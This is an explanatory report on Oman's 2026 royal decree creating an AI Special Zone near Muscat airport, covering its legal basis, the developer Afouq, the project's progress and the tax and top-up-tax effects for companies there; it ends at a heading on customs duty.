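# Oman's Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat

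## What did Oman decree in April 2026?

On 30 April 2026, Sultan Haitham bin Tarik of Oman issued Royal Decree 50/2026, which creates the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone (AI Special Zone), a special economic zone in Muscat, the governorate around the capital. The site covers about 104,000 square metres in Seeb, near Muscat International Airport. Businesses that set up there receive the tax, customs and administrative terms that Oman already offers in its other economic zones under a 2025 law.

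The decree's four articles come to about 120 words in the English translation by Decree (2026), an online database of Omani legislation. They let the public authority that supervises Oman's zones choose a manager, but include no budget, opening date, definition of an AI project or rule about AI itself. Nearly everything an investor would want to know is in other legal texts.

### Royal decrees in Omani law

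Oman is a hereditary monarchy, and its laws take the form of decrees from the Sultan. The procedure is in the Basic Statute of the State, the country's constitution, which Decree (2021) gives in English. The Council of Ministers may propose draft laws and royal decrees to the Sultan. Majlis Oman, an assembly with one elected and one appointed chamber, passes or modifies draft laws, and the Sultan ratifies and promulgates them. Between the assembly's sessions he may issue decrees that have the power of law without it. Royal decrees must conform to the Basic Statute, and no state body may issue regulations or instructions that contradict a law or a royal decree. (The Sultan changed some provisions of the statute in September 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Royal Decree amends the name ‘Public Prosecution'* (2026), but that was four months after the zone came into being.)

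A royal decree can enact a whole code of law, or it can do something as limited as founding a ministry or drawing a boundary. Royal Decree 50/2026 is the limited kind. Its preamble cites the Basic Statute, the 2020 decree that founded the zones authority and the 2025 law on zones. Unlike the preamble of the 2025 law, it does not mention a presentation to Majlis Oman. This difference is to be expected, since the 2025 law made general rules and the April decree applies them to a piece of land.

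### Special economic zones and free zones

A special economic zone is a bounded area where businesses get different tax, customs and administrative terms from those in the rest of the country. Omani law also provides for free zones, and the Law of Special Economic Zones and Free Zones (the Zones Law) covers both. The Sultan issued it as Royal Decree 38/2025 on 7 April 2025, and the Official Gazette published it on 13 April, according to *Oman issues law on special economic zones and free zones* by the accounting firm EY.

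OPAZ's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) gives the reasons for the law. OPAZ, the Public Authority for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones, licenses and supervises the zones and drafted the text. Free zones had had a general law since 2002, but special economic zones had none, and the one at Duqm, on the Arabian Sea coast, had its own decree. A government team reviewing Oman's economic legislation, chaired by the Ministry of Justice and Legal Affairs, recommended a single law. OPAZ wanted it to give both kinds of zone the same incentives, handle licensing through one online portal, and tie tax exemptions to results such as jobs and local purchasing. The law repealed the 2002 act but let existing free-zone companies and Duqm enterprises keep their existing terms.

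The English text of OPAZ's *Royal Decree 38/2025* (2025) defines a "zone" as a special economic zone and a free zone, but defines neither of those terms. The memorandum describes a special economic zone as a large urban and economic district, open to its surroundings, with industry, tourism, services and housing side by side. It describes a free zone as a limited, enclosed work area behind customs gates, mainly for foreign trade, with restrictions on housing.

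The AI Special Zone fits the first description badly, because it covers only ten hectares and is not a city. It is a special economic zone because Article I of the decree makes it one, and this classification determines which rules apply. In a free zone, OPAZ signs a management agreement with an "operator", which proposes the development plans, provides the services, and may lease the land or hold a usufruct over it (a right to use and profit from land for a set period without owning it). The Zones Law reserves the term for free zones, and its chapter on special economic zones has no operator. That chapter provides for a customs directorate under the police, a customs system that OPAZ's board must issue, and a passport office that grants visas to investors and workers. Developers may also build homes and offices for sale in special economic zones, including to foreigners.

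Commentary on the zone has tended to blur the difference between it and a free zone. Oman Observer's *Oman’s artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell* (2026), an opinion piece published in May, called it "not just another free zone", but it is not a free zone at all. The phrase "free-zone incentives" is imprecise for the same reason. This matters little for tax, since the incentives chapter of the Zones Law covers enterprises in both kinds of zone, but it could mislead a reader about who runs the zone and on what terms.

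### The two public bodies

The Sultan founded OPAZ on 18 August 2020 by Royal Decree 105/2020. Decree (2020) gives OPAZ legal personality and financial and administrative independence, and places it under the Council of Ministers. OPAZ took over the staff and assets of the Duqm authority, along with the powers of the committee that had overseen the free zones at Mazyunah, Salalah and Sohar. By April 2026 it supervised 23 special economic zones, free zones and industrial cities, according to OPAZ's *Duqm Magazine* (2026).

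On 1 March 2026, two months before the AI decree, the Sultan expanded OPAZ's powers with a new statute, published in the Official Gazette as *مرسوم سلطاني رقم 2026/39 بإصدار نظام الهيئة العامة للمناطق الاقتصادية الخاصة* (2026). With the finance ministry's consent, OPAZ's board approves leases of state land in the zones and usufruct rights over it, and sets OPAZ's fees. The board also sets the share of jobs that companies must give to Omanis, after coordinating with the labour ministry. OPAZ's president may approve exclusive licences for particular activities for limited periods, after presenting them to the board. An AI company in Muscat will therefore deal with OPAZ on most things that a landlord, a licensing office or a town council would handle elsewhere.

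The other body in the decree is the Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology (the ministry). The Sultan created it on the same day in August 2020 by merging the transport ministry with the technology and communications ministry, in a decree that Decree (2020) also translates. AI was part of its work from the start, through a national centre for space, artificial intelligence and advanced technologies, according to the ministry's *Executive Program for Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies* (2022). In *Fostering innovation through an Executive Program*, Al Alawi (2025), who directs the ministry's AI programme, described the ministry as the leader of the national AI strategy and its implementation. The ministry therefore adds knowledge of AI to OPAZ's legal powers over the zone.

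### Article I: the zone and its land

Article I of the decree creates the zone, names it and places it in the governorate of Muscat, on the land shown in an attached plan. Article 2 of the Zones Law requires a royal decree for every new zone, and the decree must set the zone's location, boundaries and incentives.

The boundaries were not public for three days. Decree (2026) posted the text on the day of issue with a note that the attachments would follow in Sunday's Gazette. The plan is now on page 7 of issue 1646, after the Arabic text, in the Official Gazette's *مرسوم سلطاني رقم 2026/50 بإنشاء منطقة الذكاء الاصطناعي الخاصة في محافظة مسقط* (2026). It is a one-page map dated 30 March 2026, a month before the decree, and shows three blocks against a coordinate grid. The printed scale, about 1 to 18 million, can only belong to the small location map of the country, because at that scale the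 site's grid lines, which are 500 metres apart, would be separated by less than the width of a hair. The plan gives no figure for the area, so anyone measuring the land from it has to use the grid.

Article I sets the zone's location but doesn't specify what may go there. The translation calls the attachment a "masterplan", which would usually show roads, plots and land uses, but the published sheet is a site map. No part of the decree limits the zone to AI companies, and artificial intelligence is mentioned only in the zone's name. In practice, OPAZ will decide which enterprises can operate there by granting or refusing the licence that the Zones Law requires each of them to obtain.

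### Article II: the manager

Under Article II, the board of OPAZ appoints "the person to manage, operate, and develop" the zone, in coordination with the ministry. The "person" can be a company, and the article sets no qualifications, term of office or deadline for the appointment.

The decree sets no selection procedure either. Article 5 of OPAZ's new statute exempts the authority from the Tender Law, which governs public procurement, so that law does not oblige the board to hold an open competition. Within about a week of the decree, Afouq, an Omani property and investment firm, announced that the authorities had chosen it to develop and operate one section of the zone (Oman Observer, *First Omani investor announced for AI Special Economic Zone*, 2026).

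The ministry's role is also uncertain. The translation now has a comma before "in coordination with", which ties the ministry to the appointment. The version from the day of issue had no comma there, and neither does the Arabic. Without the comma, the sentence could also mean that the manager must run the zone in coordination with the ministry. The first reading seems more natural because the sentence is about a duty of the board. On either reading, coordination is weaker than consent, and Article II does not expressly give the ministry a veto.

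### Article III: incentives by reference

Article III grants projects in the zone the "incentives, advantages, exemptions, and facilities" of the Zones Law but does not list them. The fifth chapter of that law contains the income tax exemption, the customs relief, the guarantee against nationalisation and the right to send profits abroad. The executive regulation, OPAZ Decision 81/2026, supplies the details. The conditions on these benefits also apply. For example, an enterprise gets its income tax exemption through a decision of the finance minister, and some industries cannot have it at all.

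The decree uses "projects" where the English text of the law uses "enterprises". This appears to be a difference in translation rather than an extension of the incentives to more beneficiaries, since OPAZ's memorandum uses "project" when it explains the same articles. If so, the incentives go only to businesses with an OPAZ licence, and an AI venture does not qualify just by renting space in the zone.

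Article 2 of the law requires each founding decree to specify the incentives, and Article III meets that requirement in a single sentence. The incentives chapter is already worded to apply to enterprises in any zone, so Article III may not add anything else.

Under the same Article 2, all Omani laws and regulations apply inside a zone, except on matters that the Zones Law or the founding decree governs by a special provision. The April decree could therefore have included special rules on data or on testing AI systems, or a richer package of incentives than the standard one, but it did not. According to OPAZ's memorandum, this flexibility is deliberate, so that the government can suit the terms to each zone. As far as the decree goes, an AI company inside the zone in Seeb is under the same general law as one outside it.

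The April decree does not give the AI Special Zone the independent standing that the sultan gave Oman's new financial centre earlier that year. Royal Decree 8/2026, of 12 January, set up the International Financial Centre of Oman, which EY's *Oman establishes International Financial Centre* (2026) describes as an independent legal and financial entity. By November, after four royal decrees, the centre had announced its own core legal framework, according to Oman Observer's *IFC Oman establishes regulatory framework* (2026).

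### Article IV: the dates

Article IV requires the decree to be published in the Official Gazette and to take effect the following day. The decree appeared in Issue 1646 on 3 May 2026, so the zone has legally existed since 4 May.

The decree was issued on 30 April. The Gazette text gives that date and its Islamic equivalent, 12 Dhu al-Qa'dah 1447, and Oman Observer's *Royal Decree establishes AI economic zone in Muscat* (2026) reported the decree the same day, a Thursday. A June client alert from the accounting firm PwC, *Royal Decrees strengthen investment cooperation and establish Oman’s AI Special Zone* (2026), mistakenly gave the date as 5 April. Its practical advice is sounder. It told businesses to watch for implementing decisions and licensing rules before relying on the incentives.

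### A standard text with one addition

Very little of the AI decree's wording is new. On 8 October 2025 the Sultan created a special economic zone at Rawdah, in the governorate of Buraimi, by Royal Decree 88/2025. The AI decree has the same preamble as the translation of that decree in Decree (2025), and the same four articles in the same order. Apart from names and places, the only difference is an eleven-word clause (in English) in Article II that brings in the ministry. A third decree, dated the same day as the Rawdah one, covers a zone in the governorate of Dhahirah. Its text in Decree (2025) follows the same pattern, except that Article III omits the word "exemptions". The omission probably changes nothing, because the Zones Law itself contains the exemptions.

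The decree follows a standard form, so its legal terms are familiar to investors, and OPAZ already administers them elsewhere. But with a change of name, the same text would also suit Rawdah or Dhahirah, which are general-purpose zones. It does not specify what Oman will offer AI companies in particular, whether computing power, access to data or lighter rules.

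## Why does Oman want an AI zone, and how far has the project got?

Royal Decree 50/2026 cites only the public interest as its reason. The next day, Qais bin Mohammed Al Yousef, the chairman of OPAZ, called the zone a "qualitative leap" towards a digital economy and part of economic diversification, according to Oman Observer's *Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat to drive digital economy* (2026). In Oman, diversification means depending less on oil and gas. The National's *Oman to build dedicated AI zone in economic diversification push* (2026) also tied the plan to Oman Vision 2040, the government's long-term development strategy.

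### Oil, gas and a small AI sector

Oil and gas made up roughly a third of Oman's economy in 2022. This estimate is based on OPAZ (2025), which reported that its zones produced 7.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) that year, equal to 11.6 per cent of non-oil activity. Non-oil activity was therefore about 65 per cent of GDP. Oil prices were high in 2022, so oil and gas probably make up a smaller share when prices are low.

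The state budget is another motive. Semafor's *Investors back Oman's AI economic zone* (2025) described the zone as one of Oman's efforts to overcome what it called a decade-long budget deficit. The week the plans for the zone became public, Oman's sovereign wealth fund also launched a lending programme to get more capital to startups. The programme was worth $5.2 billion, about 20 times the sum then reported for the zone.

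Oman's AI sector is starting small, with total investment of 60 million Omani rials (RO), or $156 million, between 2021 and 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Oman’s Sultan decrees AI special economic zone for Muscat* (2026). The outlet considered the decree a more concrete commitment than a policy announcement. It also saw the decree as a signal to foreign companies from a country that has been more cautious than the United Arab Emirates about zones that allow foreign ownership. The decree commits land and incentives, but no public money.

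### The digital-economy targets

The government's main yardstick is the digital economy's share of GDP. Middle East AI News reported a share of 2 per cent in 2021 and a target of 10 per cent for 2040. The Eleventh Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, gives an intermediate figure of about 4.2 per cent (OPAZ, 2026). Under the plan, the digital economy should grow by an average of 10.8 per cent a year after inflation.

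The digital economy has to grow faster than GDP for its share of GDP to rise. The table shows how fast the share must grow at each step, and how fast the digital economy would have to grow if GDP grew by 3 per cent a year, a rate assumed for illustration.

| Period | Share of GDP | Yearly growth in the share | Yearly growth of the digital economy, with GDP growing 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2030 | 2 to 4.2 per cent | 8.6 per cent | 11.9 per cent |
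| 2030 to 2040 | 4.2 to 10 per cent | 9.1 per cent | 12.3 per cent |
| 2021 to 2040 | 2 to 10 per cent | 8.8 per cent | 12.1 per cent |

The plan's digital economy growth rate of 10.8 per cent is below every figure in the last column. Oman could still reach a 4.2 per cent share in 2030 at that rate if the share had already risen to about 2.9 per cent by 2025. But if the same growth continued through the 2030s, the share would be about 8.7 per cent in 2040, short of the target.

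This result depends on what the 4.2 per cent refers to, and OPAZ's magazine is inconsistent. In the text of the article, the digital economy's contribution will "reach" 4.2 per cent, but in the graphic beside it, 4.2 per cent is an average. If it is the average for the five years, the share would be about 4.8 per cent in 2030, and growth of 10.8 per cent a year would then bring it to the planned 10 per cent in 2040. The average therefore fits the 2040 target better, but it also implies a share of about 3.4 per cent in 2025, two-thirds higher than four years earlier.

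A more serious problem is that neither OPAZ nor Middle East AI News defines the digital economy. A narrow definition might cover only telecommunications and IT services, while a broad one could add online retail or the digital part of banking. If the 2021 figure and the plan's figure are based on different definitions, some of the apparent growth comes only from that difference. The oil price can also distort the comparison. When it falls, GDP at current prices shrinks and every other sector's share rises, even if technology companies sell no more than before.

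The zone may account for only a small part of this growth. In May 2026 Siham al Harthy, who chairs the developer Afouq, said the initiative aimed to raise the digital economy's contribution to 4.2 per cent of GDP, Oman Observer reported. But that figure is the projection for the whole country, and neither Afouq nor OPAZ has published an estimate of the zone's share.

### The announcement at COMEX

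Before the Muscat zone, OPAZ set land aside for AI at Duqm. In 2021 it allocated 18 square kilometres there, more than 170 times the area of the Muscat site. OPAZ's *Forming a supervisory team for the zone designated for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a visit to the Duqm site by a steering committee with members from the defence ministry, the police and the telecommunications regulator, among others. OPAZ's July 2026 magazine still lists an "Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies Zone" among the industrial clusters at Duqm. The Muscat project had the same name when its developers announced it, so the two are easy to confuse.

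That announcement came on 8 September 2025, at the opening of COMEX, a technology fair in Muscat. The ministry presented the AI zone along with an alliance to promote energy-efficient AI and the Oman Digital Triangle, a plan for three linked data-centre sites. According to Muscat Daily's *Three landmark projects to drive digital growth* (2025), the zone would serve startups and institutions from Oman, the Middle East and Africa. OPAZ would manage it, and "global implementers" would be chosen through a public tender.

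Two companies were already involved, however. A.Moneim (2025), in *Oman partners with Egypt’s Prime Group to launch 1st AI zone*, reported on the same day that Afouq and Prime Group, an Egyptian conglomerate, had issued a joint statement launching the zone in partnership with the ministry. Two days later, Oman Observer's *Oman’s first AI Zone to be global hub for tech start-ups* (2025) reported that Afouq would build the infrastructure for a first phase of 100,000 square metres, run the operations and attract companies. OPAZ would regulate and supervise, and the ministry would be the technical partner. Prime Group's chief executive, Mahmoud Farrag, said that the parties had already signed an agreement and that the search for international partners had begun.

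None of these reports explains how Afouq got the job or what was left to put out to tender. The ministry may have meant a tender for later phases or specialist contractors. The government may also have dropped the tender, since OPAZ was exempt from the Tender Law and did not have to hold one.

The reports also differed about the money. Middle East AI News' *Oman, Egypt partners announced $265 million AI zone* (2025) described the project as backed by a $265 million investment, and Semafor said the investors were "pouring" that sum into it. Oman Observer wrote more cautiously that the partnership "envisages investment inflows" of around RO 100 million, about the same amount. Expected inflows could include money from future tenants, lenders or funds, so the figure does not show that Afouq and Prime Group had $265 million of their own to spend.

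### Is Afouq's project the zone in the decree?

The Sultan issued the decree almost eight months after COMEX. The officials' statements of 1 May, as Oman Observer reported them, still left the choice of a manager to OPAZ's board and did not mention Afouq. On 4 May, Afouq announced that it had a licence to develop, operate and manage a plot of about 105,000 square metres within the zone.

Afouq's plot must be the entire zone, allowing for rounding, because the zone covers only about 104,000 square metres, although Oman Observer called the plot a section of it. The location in Seeb, the developer and the two public bodies also match the 2025 announcement, and Oman Observer's May report treated Afouq's licence as a continuation of that project. By late August, Oman Observer's *Oman’s first AI SEZ to attract RO 106 million* (2026) described Afouq simply as "the developer and operator of the zone".

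The Afouq project and the AI Special Zone are therefore almost certainly the same thing. It is less clear whether OPAZ's board has formally appointed Afouq as zone manager under Article II of the decree. OPAZ's July magazine has an article about the zone with the heading "Afouq to Lead Development and Operations", but the text under that heading covers the regulatory framework and does not mention the company. Earlier, the article describes the appointment as one that the board "shall" make. The heading suggests that OPAZ accepts Afouq's account, but a published board decision would be much better evidence.

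Prime Group's role is even less certain. Oman Observer mentioned the partnership in its May report but did not name the company in its August one, in which Afouq's chairperson discussed the investment, the construction schedule and possible partners. Prime Group may have left the project, or the chairperson may only have been speaking for her own company.

The August report also shows that the plan has become smaller. In September 2025, the plan was for RO 100 million and 100,000 square metres in the first phase alone, with more to follow. By August 2026, Afouq estimated RO 106 million ($275 million) for the whole zone, with three phases on about 104,000 square metres. Expanding onto neighbouring land would presumably take another royal decree.

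### The site and its intended uses

The land is next to the Civil Aviation Authority's building, close to Muscat International Airport. Al Yousef gave this location on 1 May, although Oman Observer's *Strategic airport location for Oman’s AI Special Zone* treated the July magazine as the first official indication of it. OPAZ chose the site for its links to existing infrastructure and logistics services, which it expects will make the site more attractive to investors.

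The zone covers 10.4 hectares, about the area of a square with sides of 320 metres. Earlier plans for the same airport district were far larger. Oman Observer's *Muscat Airport City set to make further headway* (2020) described a development of more than 350 hectares around the airport, including a free zone of 152 hectares, nearly 15 times the area of the AI Special Zone. The smallest of the five districts, for hotels and hospitality, was to cover 12 hectares, which is still more than the AI Special Zone. DHL had committed to a storage facility there of 50,000 square metres, almost half the size of the AI Special Zone.

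The list of target industries is long for a ten-hectare site. Al Yousef named AI, semiconductors and robotics. Manal Al Abri, who is responsible for investment contracts at OPAZ, added cybersecurity, data centres and the Internet of Things (everyday devices and machines with network connections). A graphic in OPAZ's magazine also lists quantum computing and space applications, but it limits semiconductors to "chip design", which engineers can do in an office. That makes the list more realistic, since the site would have little room for a chip factory alongside everything else.

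Most of the planned buildings would suit a technology park. OPAZ's magazine lists laboratories, business incubators, flexible offices, training centres and community spaces. In August, Oman Observer also reported plans for a data centre, cloud computing infrastructure and prototyping facilities, as well as negotiations with foreign universities about a specialised AI university. Muscat already has a technology park, Knowledge Oasis Muscat, which the magazine calls Oman's first specialised technology zone. The published plans do not cover how the two would divide the work.

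Officials have also emphasised different kinds of tenant. Said al Maawali, the minister of transport, communications and information technology, has described the zone mainly as a place for startups to grow and expand abroad. Al Yousef has focused more on attracting global technology companies. A zone can house both, but the choice affects what Afouq should build first, because a young company may need a few desks and some investors, while a multinational may want its own building.

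The government has promised a roadmap that will address such questions and include a governance framework, a division of responsibilities, policies and procedures for investors, and a system for measuring the zone's economic effects. OPAZ had begun work on it by 1 May, according to Oman Observer, and in July the magazine reported that OPAZ and the ministry were still developing it. Neither gave a publication date. The zone's published aims include jobs, exports and foreign investment, but OPAZ has not yet set numerical targets against which to measure the zone's performance.

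### The state of the project in December 2026

By early December 2026, the zone had a founding decree, legal boundaries and a developer that says it holds a licence. There was no public record of a tender, a board decision naming the manager, a finished roadmap, a tenant or any building work. Afouq expects construction of the first phase to begin in the fourth quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the decree and more than two years after COMEX. It says it is in discussions with Microsoft and IBM but has not announced an agreement with either.

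OPAZ's publications contain little about the zone outside the article devoted to it. The July magazine lists 189 investment opportunities across the zones and industrial cities, none of them in the AI Special Zone. Its account of the OPAZ board's second meeting of the year, which reviewed progress in the new zones, covers the airport free zone, Rawdah and Dhahirah, but not the AI zone. The menu of zones on OPAZ's website did not include the AI zone in August either, although this means less, because the menu also left out Rawdah and Dhahirah, where work was under way. In October, Arab News' *Oman signs $790m in investment deals across industrial zones* (2026) reported 28 new agreements worth RO 304 million in total and mentioned projects in Sohar, Duqm and Salalah, but none in the AI zone.

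Rawdah, a zone the Sultan founded by a near-identical decree in October 2025, has progressed faster than the AI Special Zone. In February 2026, OPAZ (2026) reported a signed agreement with a company to develop and operate Rawdah. The developer started preparing the land in the first quarter of 2026, within six months of the decree. Seven months after its own decree, the AI Special Zone had not reached that stage. The airport free zone was much slower. Its backers were still seeking final approvals in September 2020, and construction of the first phase began in 2024. If Afouq keeps to its schedule, the AI zone will progress faster than the airport free zone did.

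The AI zone's planned investment is small compared with that in OPAZ's other zones. Committed investment in those zones, meaning money pledged in signed agreements, was RO 22.4 billion at the end of 2025. Afouq's RO 106 million would add less than half of one per cent. A single South Korean company plans to invest almost as much, RO 96.2 million, in an electric vehicle and battery factory at Duqm, according to OPAZ's magazine. That company has signed a land agreement with OPAZ, whereas the RO 106 million is an estimate of what the AI zone will attract, and Afouq has not published a breakdown of who would provide it.

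## What taxes and customs duties would companies in the zone avoid?

The largest cost that a company in the AI Special Zone could avoid is income tax, which Oman normally charges at 15 per cent of profit. The Zones Law exempts companies from it for ten years, or for up to 30 if their activity is on a favoured list. That list has included AI technologies and data centres since September 2026. The law also waives customs duty on equipment, but computers probably enter Oman duty-free already. The largest multinationals may have to pay a separate top-up tax that offsets most of what they save.

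These reliefs, which are the same in all of Oman's zones, are in Articles 27 to 29 of the law.

### The ten-year exemption

Article 27 exempts an enterprise from "all types of taxes imposed by the Income Tax Law", in OPAZ's English text. To get the exemption, a company needs a decision by the finance minister as well as its OPAZ licence. The article's phrase "are exempt" sounds like an entitlement, but EY wrote more cautiously of "qualifying enterprises" and expected the executive regulation to set criteria. In its memorandum, OPAZ also expected there to be criteria, agreed with the finance ministry and the Tax Authority. An investor would be wise to get the minister's decision before leaving tax out of a business plan.

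The ten-year exemption runs from the day the enterprise starts its activity, not from its first profit. A company that opened in 2029 would be exempt until 2039, whether it first made money in 2030 or in 2038. It also could not easily delay opening until business conditions improved, because under Article 11 an enterprise that misses its approved starting date loses its licence unless OPAZ accepts its reasons and grants more time.

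Exempt companies must still file tax returns, with the same documents as any other company. OPAZ says this is to comply with international standards and to keep a reliable record of how companies in the zones perform. The returns should also let the government calculate how much revenue it is giving up.

Expansions are less certain to get these incentives. Article 39 allows it, under rules that OPAZ's board sets. The board therefore decides whether a data-centre hall that opens in year eight gets ten years of its own or only the two that remain. This matters because data-centre companies often build one hall at a time.

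The exemption gives companies in the zone an advantage over those elsewhere in Muscat. According to PwC's *Tax credits and incentives*, Oman now grants new income tax exemptions outside the zones only to manufacturers, for five years and without renewal, so a software company in an ordinary office block would not qualify.

### Businesses that cannot have it

Article 27 excludes banks and other financial institutions, insurers, reinsurers, construction companies, land and sea transport companies, and enterprises "working in the field of providing telecommunication services". OPAZ says these businesses are excluded because they operate across borders. That is true of a shipping line or a reinsurer, but a local building contractor rarely works across borders and a cloud company nearly always does, so the explanation is of little help with borderline cases.

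The exclusions depend on a company's industry, regardless of the technology it uses. A start-up that uses AI to lend money could count as a financial institution, and one that runs self-driving lorries could count as a land transport company. Air transport is not on the list of exclusions, so a drone-delivery firm would have a better claim to the exemptions than the lorry firm.

An ordinary data centre almost certainly qualifies for the ten-year exemption. The executive regulation lists data centres among the activities for which the exemption can be renewed, and a business could not renew an exemption it never had. Data centres are still the most important borderline case for this zone, because they provide network connections to the computers they house, which resembles telecommunications.

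Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, have a slightly weaker case. A company that runs its own data centre in the zone can make the same argument, but one that resells capacity from servers elsewhere would have to show that it provides computing, and not mainly the connection to it.

Telephone companies would have the most difficulty qualifying for the exemption, because the exclusion covers the whole enterprise, not just its telecommunications revenue. If an operator opened a data centre in the zone through its main company, the Tax Authority could refuse to exempt any of the profit. A separate subsidiary that sold only data-centre services would have a stronger claim, but adding internet access might put that claim at risk.

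It is also unclear whether Afouq, the zone's developer, would be exempt. Article 27 covers enterprises and operators, but only free zones have operators. It does not mention real estate developers, which the law treats as a separate group with their own licence. To earn tax-free income from the zone, Afouq would therefore have to be an enterprise itself, and tax officials would have to accept that it was not a construction company. Its announced licence to develop, operate and manage the land does not settle either point.

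### Which activities can renew

The exemption is renewable for "two similar periods", for a total of 30 years, but only for "activities of a special nature". The law left that phrase to be defined in the executive regulation. In the meantime, OPAZ described these activities only as having high added value and contributing to innovation and development.

OPAZ's chairman missed an April 2026 deadline to issue the regulation. In June, StackCue, a commercial website with a guide to tax in Oman's zones, noted that the regulation was still unpublished. So when the Sultan founded the AI Special Zone, nobody outside government could say whether an AI company there would be exempt from tax for ten years or 30.

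OPAZ's *Decision 81/2026* (2026) answered the question in September. The Omani newspaper Shabiba summarised its contents from the Official Gazette, in Shabiba's *«إعفاءات وتملك حر وغرامات 50 ألفًا».. لائحة جديدة للمناطق الاقتصادية* (2026). The special activities include:

- advanced technology industries, data centres, AI technologies and innovation
- heavy manufacturing
- green industries, renewable energy, and green hydrogen and its derivatives
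- logistics and cargo handling in ports
- food security projects
- pharmaceutical, medical and biotechnology projects, and recycling

The regulation adds other activities to these. *Tax exemptions for industries in Oman zones* (Prabhu, 2026) describes the range as "broad".

AI and data centres are therefore on the list by name. Semiconductors, which OPAZ's chairman had presented as one of the zone's target industries, are not among the activities Shabiba names. A chip factory or a robot maker would very probably count as an advanced technology industry. It is less clear whether a chip-design office would qualify, because it manufactures nothing, although it could argue that its work is innovation. This matters in Seeb because design is the only part of the semiconductor business included in OPAZ's graphic of the zone.

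The phrase "AI technologies" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a company that trains its own models and clearly should not cover an accounting firm that uses a chatbot. Most of the software industry falls between these cases, since it now builds AI into its products and writes much of its code with AI. If officials interpret the phrase broadly, almost any software company could claim 30 years, but if they interpret it narrowly, many of the start-ups the ministry hopes to attract would get only ten.

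The list covers all of OPAZ's zones. A data centre at Duqm or Salalah can apply for the same renewals as one in the AI zone, and the nearby free zone at Muscat's airport should be able to offer the same terms. Since the income tax is the same, an AI company will choose between Oman's zones based on land, power, staff and neighbours.

The Zones Law is generally less generous to new companies than the earlier rules. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) lists existing companies' exemptions as 30 years in Salalah, Al Mazunah and Duqm, and 25 years in Sohar. Those companies keep their terms, but new ones start with ten years. StackCue presents the older exemptions as current under the 2025 law, which could mislead new investors. For activities on the special list, two renewals would bring the total to 30 years, matching the longest of the earlier terms.

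Investors cannot count on those later years, though, since KPMG describes the extension as "subject to approvals". The list is also part of a regulation that OPAZ's chairman issues, so the government could probably shorten it without a new royal decree. A company that opens in 2029 will need its first renewal in 2039, under the rules in force then.

### What the exemption is worth to a profitable company

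A company with a taxable profit of RO 2 million ($5.2 million) a year would owe RO 300,000 a year in tax outside the zone, at 15 per cent, and nothing inside it. The table shows the total saving, first without discounting and then at its value on the day the company opens. The second figure discounts later savings by 8 per cent a year, because money in year 25 is worth much less to an investor than money now. The calculation assumes a steady profit and tax due at the end of each year.

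| Length of exemption | Total saving | Value at the start, discounted at 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | RO 3.0 million | RO 2.01 million |
| 20 years (one renewal) | RO 6.0 million | RO 2.95 million |
| 30 years (two renewals) | RO 9.0 million | RO 3.38 million |

The two renewals triple the undiscounted total but raise the discounted value by only about two-thirds. The first ten years, which are also the most certain, therefore make up 60 per cent of the discounted value over 30 years.

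Higher costs could easily cancel the saving. If the company makes its RO 2 million profit on sales of RO 10 million, its costs are RO 8 million. It would be no better off in the zone if expensive electricity or a shortage of engineers made its costs there 3.75 per cent higher than in a place with a 15 per cent tax. A difference of that size is quite possible for a data centre, because electricity is one of its main expenses.

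### Why start-ups gain less

A company with no profit owes no income tax, so the exemption saves it nothing. Many start-ups make no profit for years, and under Article 27 those years still count towards the ten years of exemption.

If the company in the example made no profit for five years and then RO 2 million a year, it would save RO 1.5 million in its first exemption period. The present value of that saving at the start of the period would be RO 0.82 million, about 40 per cent of the figure for the company with steady profits. These figures overstate the benefit, because Oman lets ordinary companies carry losses forward for five years, so outside the zone the company would have owed less than the full 15 per cent in its first profitable years.

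The renewals are therefore worth more to such a company than the original exemption. They would add RO 1.36 million in discounted value over years 11 to 30, if the company lasted that long and officials accepted it as an AI business. Very small companies would save less. Oman already taxes some of them at only 3 per cent, or RO 600 on a profit of RO 20,000.

A tax exemption fits poorly with the ministry's description of the zone as mainly a place for start-ups. Start-ups do not yet owe the tax in their first years, so cheap offices, computing credits or grants would help them more.

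### Why large multinationals may gain little

Large multinationals such as Microsoft and IBM, with which Afouq says it is in discussions, may still have to pay tax on their profits in the zone. More than 140 countries and territories have agreed on a plan for such companies to pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate, and Oman has put this into effect with a top-up tax. According to StackCue, the tax has applied since 1 January 2025 to groups with revenue above 750 million euros and may offset the exemption in the zones.

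To calculate the top-up tax, a group divides the total income tax it pays in Oman by its total profits there, which gives its effective rate. If that rate is below 15 per cent, the group pays the difference on most of its Omani profit. For a subsidiary with a full exemption, the effective rate is zero, so the difference is the full 15 per cent. Article 27 does not remove the top-up tax, because it covers only taxes under the Income Tax Law, and Oman introduced the top-up tax in a separate law, Royal Decree 70/2024.

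The revenue threshold applies to the whole group worldwide, so a group can owe the tax even on a small Muscat office. If Oman did not collect the tax, other countries where the group operates could collect it under the same international plan. Oman would then lose the revenue, and the group would still pay.

The exemption still has some value, because the international model rules, on which Oman based its tax, leave part of the profit out. The part is a percentage of the group's local payroll and of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. Both percentages are falling each year and will settle at 5 per cent in 2033. Here is what they would mean at that level for two subsidiaries that each make a profit of RO 2 million:

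| | Software office | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | RO 1 million | RO 1 million |
| Tangible assets | RO 1 million | RO 20 million |
| Profit left out of the top-up tax | RO 100,000 | RO 1.05 million |
| Top-up tax at 15 per cent | RO 285,000 | RO 142,500 |
| Saving that remains, out of RO 300,000 | RO 15,000 | RO 157,500 |

The software office would keep 5 per cent of its saving and the data centre a little over half. For the biggest foreign companies, the exemption therefore mainly encourages installing expensive equipment, but a ten-hectare site has room for only a limited amount. It benefits research offices and regional headquarters much less, although they would fit there more easily.

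A mid-sized company with steady profits and worldwide revenue below the threshold gains the most, because it earns enough profit to use the exemption and is too small to owe the top-up tax.

### Customs duty on equipment and exports

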